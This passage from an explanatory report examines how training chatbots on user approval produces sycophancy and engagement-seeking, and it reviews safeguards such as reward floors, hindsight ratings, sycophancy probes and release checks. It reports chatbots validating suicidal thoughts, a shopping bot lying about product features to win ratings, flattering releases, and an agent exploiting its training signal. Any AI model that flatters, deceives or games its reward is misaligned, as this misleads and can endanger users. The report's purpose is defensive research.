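The most serious harms are known from lawsuits and press reports. The Decoder mentions a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini drove a man to suicide and another alleging that ChatGPT validated a teenager's suicidal thoughts. Anderson and colleagues describe press accounts of people who talked to a chatbot for days, slept and ate less, and became convinced of strange ideas. In some accounts, relatives or friends called emergency services, and the user ended up in hospital or jail.

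These accounts describe possible harms but do not establish how often they happen or what caused them. A transcript can show that a chatbot encouraged a delusion, but usually not what would have happened without the chatbot or whether training on ratings produced the reply. People already in crisis use these systems, and about one conversation in 300 in the Claude study contained signs of severe vulnerability, so some users would have become worse whatever the chatbot wrote. Case reports are still useful for designing tests, such as one that checks whether a chatbot changes its approach when an excited user mentions not having slept.

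Anderson and colleagues also predict that the way companies train and sell chatbots will harm users. Regret or progress may take months to show, so companies train on faster signals such as approval, and a company that charges by use or aims for return visits has little reason to correct this. The experiments support parts of this argument. People preferred advice that made them less willing to apologise, and a well-timed hint kept them in the conversation longer. None of the experiments measured how much a commercial chatbot harms its users over months, and the size of that harm depends on what else the company rewards.

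Competition could limit the damage if harmed users left, but they would first have to notice that something was wrong. Many people did object to the GPT-4o update, whose flattery was obvious. In the goodbye experiments, however, the reply that kept people longest did not make them more likely to want to quit.

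## Safeguards in training and the decision to release

Users can't complain about a harm they haven't noticed, so the developer has to look for it. The first chance to do so is when the developer combines several rewards into one, and the last is when someone decides whether to release the trained model.

### Weighted sums and floors

Developers often multiply each reward by a weight and add the results. Suppose a chatbot has two possible answers to a question.

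| Answer | Helpfulness | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and approval a weight of w, X scores 0.56 + 0.2w and Y scores 0.42 + 0.9w. Y scores higher once w exceeds 0.2, so a developer who raises w from 0.15 to 0.25 to please more users changes the winner from X to Y.

A floor is a minimum score that an answer must reach, however high its approval rating. With a helpfulness floor of 0.7, the system rejects Y and chooses X, regardless of how heavily it weights approval. In reinforcement learning, the developer can reward answers below the floor for helpfulness alone, while keeping those rewards lower than the reward for any answer above the floor. Training can then still improve the policy when all its answers fall below the floor.

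Even with a minimum helpfulness score, the approval weight has to be small, because training can still sacrifice helpfulness above the minimum. At an approval weight of 0.5, for example, an answer with helpfulness 0.71 and approval 1.0 scores 1.00, while an answer with helpfulness 0.95 and approval 0.5 scores 0.92.

Floors also make errors in the helpfulness score more harmful. Suppose the helpfulness model scores short answers too low and gives Y 0.6 when it deserves 0.8. Y is then as helpful as X and better liked, but the floor rejects it whatever the approval weight. A score that is too high can let a persuasive false answer through. Developers can look for both kinds of error by having experts check a few hundred answers that scored just above or just below the floor.

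If the helpfulness model was trained on comparisons, its scores are not comparable across prompts, so a fixed floor will be strict on some prompts and lax on others. A safer floor in that case is set separately for each prompt, for example at the average score of the reference model's answers to it.

Little direct evidence supports floors in chatbots. Researchers at Meta proposed rewarding hearts only on helpful replies but did not test this. Mixing safety examples into the training data is no substitute for a floor, since it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in simulations by Williams and colleagues.

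### Ratings given after the outcome

A developer can also change when people give their ratings. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot had access to a table of three products and their features, but the customer did not, so a customer who needed a television with 8K resolution had to rely on what the chatbot told them.

In ordinary training, the customer rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation, when a false claim that a product has 8K resolution still pleases them. In a method called hindsight simulation, a language model played the customer and decided whether to buy. It was then told whether the product met the requirement, and only then judged which of two conversations had been more satisfactory. The chatbot could influence the customer's expectations but not the product itself, so it had less to gain from lying.

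The researchers measured the customer's actual benefit separately. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so spending $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8. With a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction, but the average benefit fell below zero, so the simulated customers would on average have done better to buy nothing. Training on hindsight ratings raised both satisfaction and benefit.

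They then tested two versions of an eight-billion-parameter model with 200 people.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost identical, so an A/B test based on them would have given no reason to choose the model that served customers far better.

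The test by Liang and colleagues is good evidence for shopping advice, where facts such as whether a television has 8K resolution can be checked. The test was simple, with ten scenarios, pre-written chatbot replies and imaginary purchases. Decisions such as whether to leave a job or a partner have no established correct answer, so a simulated outcome would reflect the simulator's assumptions. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulations.

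For factual answers, employing raters who can check them is often enough. These raters need the source documents, enough time and sometimes expert knowledge. The replication by Chandna and colleagues suggests that the reward model needs the documents too. Checking costs more per rating, so it makes sense to reserve it for claims that ordinary users can't verify.

### Longer-term satisfaction

Real outcomes avoid the simulator's errors, but they arrive late and may depend on many replies. Anderson and colleagues describe a person who repeatedly asks a chatbot about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer the first time. After weeks of such answers, the person may wish they had faced the truth sooner, but no single reply was clearly at fault.

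The cheapest of three proposed ways to train on longer-term outcomes would be to score each reply for qualities that psychologists connect with wellbeing, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. Researchers would first have to confirm that these qualities predict better outcomes for chatbot users.

A second model could instead predict the eventual outcome from the conversation so far, and each reply's score would be the change in that prediction. Suppose the predicted chance of a good outcome starts at 50%, then moves to 60%, 35% and 40% after three replies. The replies score +10, −25 and +5 points, so the second gets most of the blame. The scores sum to the total change of −10.

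Credits of this kind can speed up learning without changing which policy is best, as long as the developer adds them to a reward for the real outcome. If the predictions replace that reward, the policy can learn to exploit their errors, as with any other reward model.

The most resource-intensive method compares whole series of conversations and favours those that ended in less regret or greater clarity. It does not need to divide credit among individual replies, but each training example may take months to collect.

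Anderson and colleagues did not train a model with any of these proposals. They accept that follow-up surveys are noisy and can intrude on privacy, and recommend surveying only volunteers and collecting as little information as possible. Because a model trained for wellbeing could become paternalistic, they would offer it as an optional mode. Users would choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach, and could overrule its advice.

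Late outcomes are easier to use for choosing between finished models. If the developer assigns users to two models at random, it can attribute a difference in later regret to the models without knowing which outputs caused it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in regret from 30% to 25%, the developer needs about 1,250 survey answers for each model. If one person in ten answers, that means 12,500 invitations each, which is feasible for a large product. The developer should also check that the two groups answer at similar rates, since a model that drives unhappy users away will have fewer of them in its survey.

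### Using clicks to choose examples

A developer who doesn't trust a signal enough to optimise for it can still use it to choose training examples, as Nie and colleagues did with their models of user reactions.

*Quality Over Clicks* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at Alibaba, which suggests questions that shoppers can tap to continue a conversation with a shopping assistant. The researchers had too few clicks to train a reliable reward model; an earlier system of this kind had needed more than 20 million interactions. They also worried that a tempting suggestion, such as a question about an iPhone 15 for one Philippine peso, might not lead to anything useful.

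They therefore used clicks to choose examples for fine-tuning a four-billion-parameter model. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the quality of its suggestions. A larger language model judged whether the assistant could answer the suggested question, whether the question was realistic, and whether it added something to the shopper's request.

The reward was the product of these three scores, so a suggestion that scored zero on any of them got no reward. An average would give 0.67 to a suggestion that scored 1, 1 and 0. Multiplication is also harsh on suggestions that are fairly good at everything, since three scores of 0.8 give only 0.51.

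The researchers measured how often every suggestion for a query passed all three checks.

| Training | Queries with only good suggestions |
|---|---|
| None | 36.7% |
| Fine-tuning on clicked examples | 50.5% |
| Quality reward | 51.9% |
| Clicked examples, then quality reward | 76.9% |
| The same, plus repeated training on difficult queries | 86.1% |

Clicks were useful as a source of examples. Another language model graded the suggestions by the same three criteria as the reward. This favours models trained on that reward, but the grader agreed with human annotators on 90.4% of a sample of 500 suggestions.

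In a live test, the final system produced 6.81% more chat activity, 6.24% more buyers and 8.47% more orders than a baseline. This shows that a company can train for quality and still increase engagement, at least where a useless suggestion wastes the shopper's time. It does not show that quality works better than clicks as a reward, because the test did not include a model trained to earn clicks, and the baseline had also gone through reinforcement learning, probably with the same quality reward. Sales figures also do not measure whether shoppers were happy with their purchases.

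If the scoring service still failed after several attempts, the software recorded a reward of zero, which Sun and colleagues call neutral. But zero was also the score for a suggestion that failed a check, so a network fault could penalise a good suggestion. Leaving such examples out would be better, but only when the fault has nothing to do with the model's output. Cursor's agent learned to produce invalid commands because the company discarded the examples that contained them.

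### Counting habits and penalising flattery

Software can easily measure stylistic habits such as length, emojis, exclamation marks, opening compliments, questions and goodbyes. A developer can run each new version of a model on the same prompts as the previous version and investigate any large change in these measures.

Counting detects only the habits on the list. It would also miss the most harmful part of the sycophantic advice in the *Science* study, which was its endorsement of the user's conduct. A warm tone did not matter in that study, and a chatbot can drop the compliments while still telling people they were right.

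Papadatos and Freedman tried to detect sycophancy inside the reward model. As a reward model reads an answer, its network produces thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. The researchers collected answers labelled as sycophantic or not and trained a small classifier, called a linear probe, to distinguish them from a weighted sum of the activations. The probe gives positive scores to sycophantic answers and negative scores to others. The new reward is

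R − λS,

where R is the original reward, S is the probe's score and λ sets the size of the penalty.

To choose λ, the researchers generated 32 comments on each poem in a calibration set and measured how much R and S varied between comments on the same poem. They set λ so that the penalty varied 0.75 times as much as the original reward. If R typically varies by 2 points and S by 5, λ is 0.3. A flattering comment with R = 1.5 and S = 2 then scores 0.9, while a candid one with R = 1 and S = −1 scores 1.3.

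With the penalty, selecting comments on 300 poems by the UltraRM reward model's score made them less sycophantic, whereas selecting by the original score made them more so. This is encouraging because the penalty did not depend on raters noticing the flattery.

The researchers tested the penalty only with best-of-N, using at most 32 comments. Reinforcement learning optimizes much more strongly and could produce flattery that the probe misses, and Papadatos and Freedman warn that probes can be brittle. They also left open how much the penalty reduces usefulness. A developer should therefore judge the trained model with a separate sycophancy test, never with the probe used to train it.

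Other methods of reducing sycophancy have had trouble generalising. According to Papadatos and Freedman, one team fine-tuned models on examples in which the correct answer did not depend on the user's opinion. This reduced sycophancy by 20% on average for one set of survey questions, but the improvement did not carry over to questions about philosophy and politics. Another team adjusted a model's activations directly, but pushing them in the supposedly sycophantic direction sometimes reduced sycophancy too.

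### A release procedure

None of these safeguards is reliable enough to replace a check before release. At the time of the April 2025 update, OpenAI checked models with offline tests, hands-on testing by experts, safety tests and a small A/B test. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It was also researching emotional reliance and chatbots that mirror their users, but had not made this work part of the release process.

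A developer who trains on ratings could use the following procedure:

1. Set a limit for each test before seeing any results, and name someone who can block the release. This person should not be responsible for the product's growth.
2. Have experts check a blind sample of answers from the new and current models. Block the release if accuracy falls, or if ordinary raters approve more of the wrong answers, by more than the limit.
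3. Run the usual tests with harmful requests, then test conversations with isolated, distressed and dependent users. Block the release if the model encourages harm more often.
4. Test for sycophancy by changing the user's stated opinion and by pushing back on correct answers. Compare the model with both the current version and a fixed older one.
5. Break down the results by language, age group, topic and amount of use. Retest any group that does worse on fresh data, and block the release if the problem persists.
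6. Ask about ten experienced testers to use the new and current models without knowing which is which. Each tester writes down specific objections before discussing them with the others.
7. Run an A/B test only if the model has passed the other checks, and survey a random sample of users a week or more later.

A favourable A/B test should never override a failure in steps 2 to 5. A tester's objection should block the release if a second tester independently describes the same behaviour. The block ends when a test written for that behaviour shows that the behaviour is no more common than in the current model. If nobody can devise such a test, the person named in step 1 decides whether to lift the block and records the reason.

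Requiring two testers to object before a release is delayed is a compromise between missed problems and false alarms. Suppose each of ten testers has a 10% chance of making an unfounded objection. If one objection were enough, 65% of harmless releases would be delayed. Two or more testers would object to 26% of harmless releases, and they would object to the same behaviour even less often. If each tester has a 40% chance of noticing a real problem, at least two will notice it 95% of the time. These figures assume that the testers work independently, so they should write down their judgments before discussing them.

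Step 4 includes a fixed older version to catch gradual change. If each release may be two percentage points more sycophantic than the last, five releases can add ten points without failing a test. The current model is also not always a safe standard, because the version OpenAI restored in its 2025 rollback was itself too flattering.

Retesting in step 5 matters because a developer who examines 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level should expect one false alarm. Small groups may also need extra test conversations, since ordinary traffic on a product with few elderly users will provide little evidence about them.

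Under this rule, the testers' unease about the April 2025 update would have led to a sycophancy test before launch. Written objections would also have left a clearer record. OpenAI says that some testers were more concerned about tone and style and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that employees were already discussing it. The rule would sometimes delay a good model because testers were used to the old one, but a targeted test should settle most of those cases quickly.

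### OpenAI's commitments

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release. It would block releases based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some models early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

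These commitments address the main failure, but they set no thresholds and don't specify how many objections would be enough to stop a release. Adding a test does not help much without a limit on acceptable results. For example, xAI measured sycophancy in Grok 4.1, found a rate about three times that of the previous model, and released it.

OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) ruled out using its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. It also committed to limiting personalisation in ChatGPT and its other consumer products. A user's history can change default behaviours that the Spec classes as guidelines, such as avoiding swearing, but must not override any higher-ranking principle. OpenAI encouraged outside developers to adopt this limit but did not require them to.

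The company published a later version in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the model should also not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

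In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new version of the spec with the previous one and finds the red lines unchanged. He quotes a passage from the new version that criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". For instance, if a user wants to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually want as a decision the user has already made. This guidance would have been useful for the Claude users who regretted sending messages that the chatbot had drafted.

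The Spec sets out OpenAI's intentions and is not evidence of how its models behave. Constantin reports the company's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and the October 2025 version made the same admission. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on hard cases. The best evidence of progress would be successive models' scores on the same sycophancy test, along with the score that would have blocked each release.

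### Other developers and the law

Other developers treat engagement differently. Anthropic's constitution for Claude discourages excessive engagement or reliance that is not in the user's genuine interest. Chai and Meta's character team say they train for engagement. MiniMax has moved from usage figures toward tests for definite errors. These differences partly reflect the products, since people use character apps for entertainment, but a lonely user can come to depend on either a character app or a general assistant.

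The law restricts some effects of engagement-seeking design more than it restricts the training itself. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban probably doesn't cover a chatbot that delays a goodbye by a minute.

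California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, applies to companion chatbots. Operators must have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. As signed, the law did not prohibit operators from training on continued chats or return visits.
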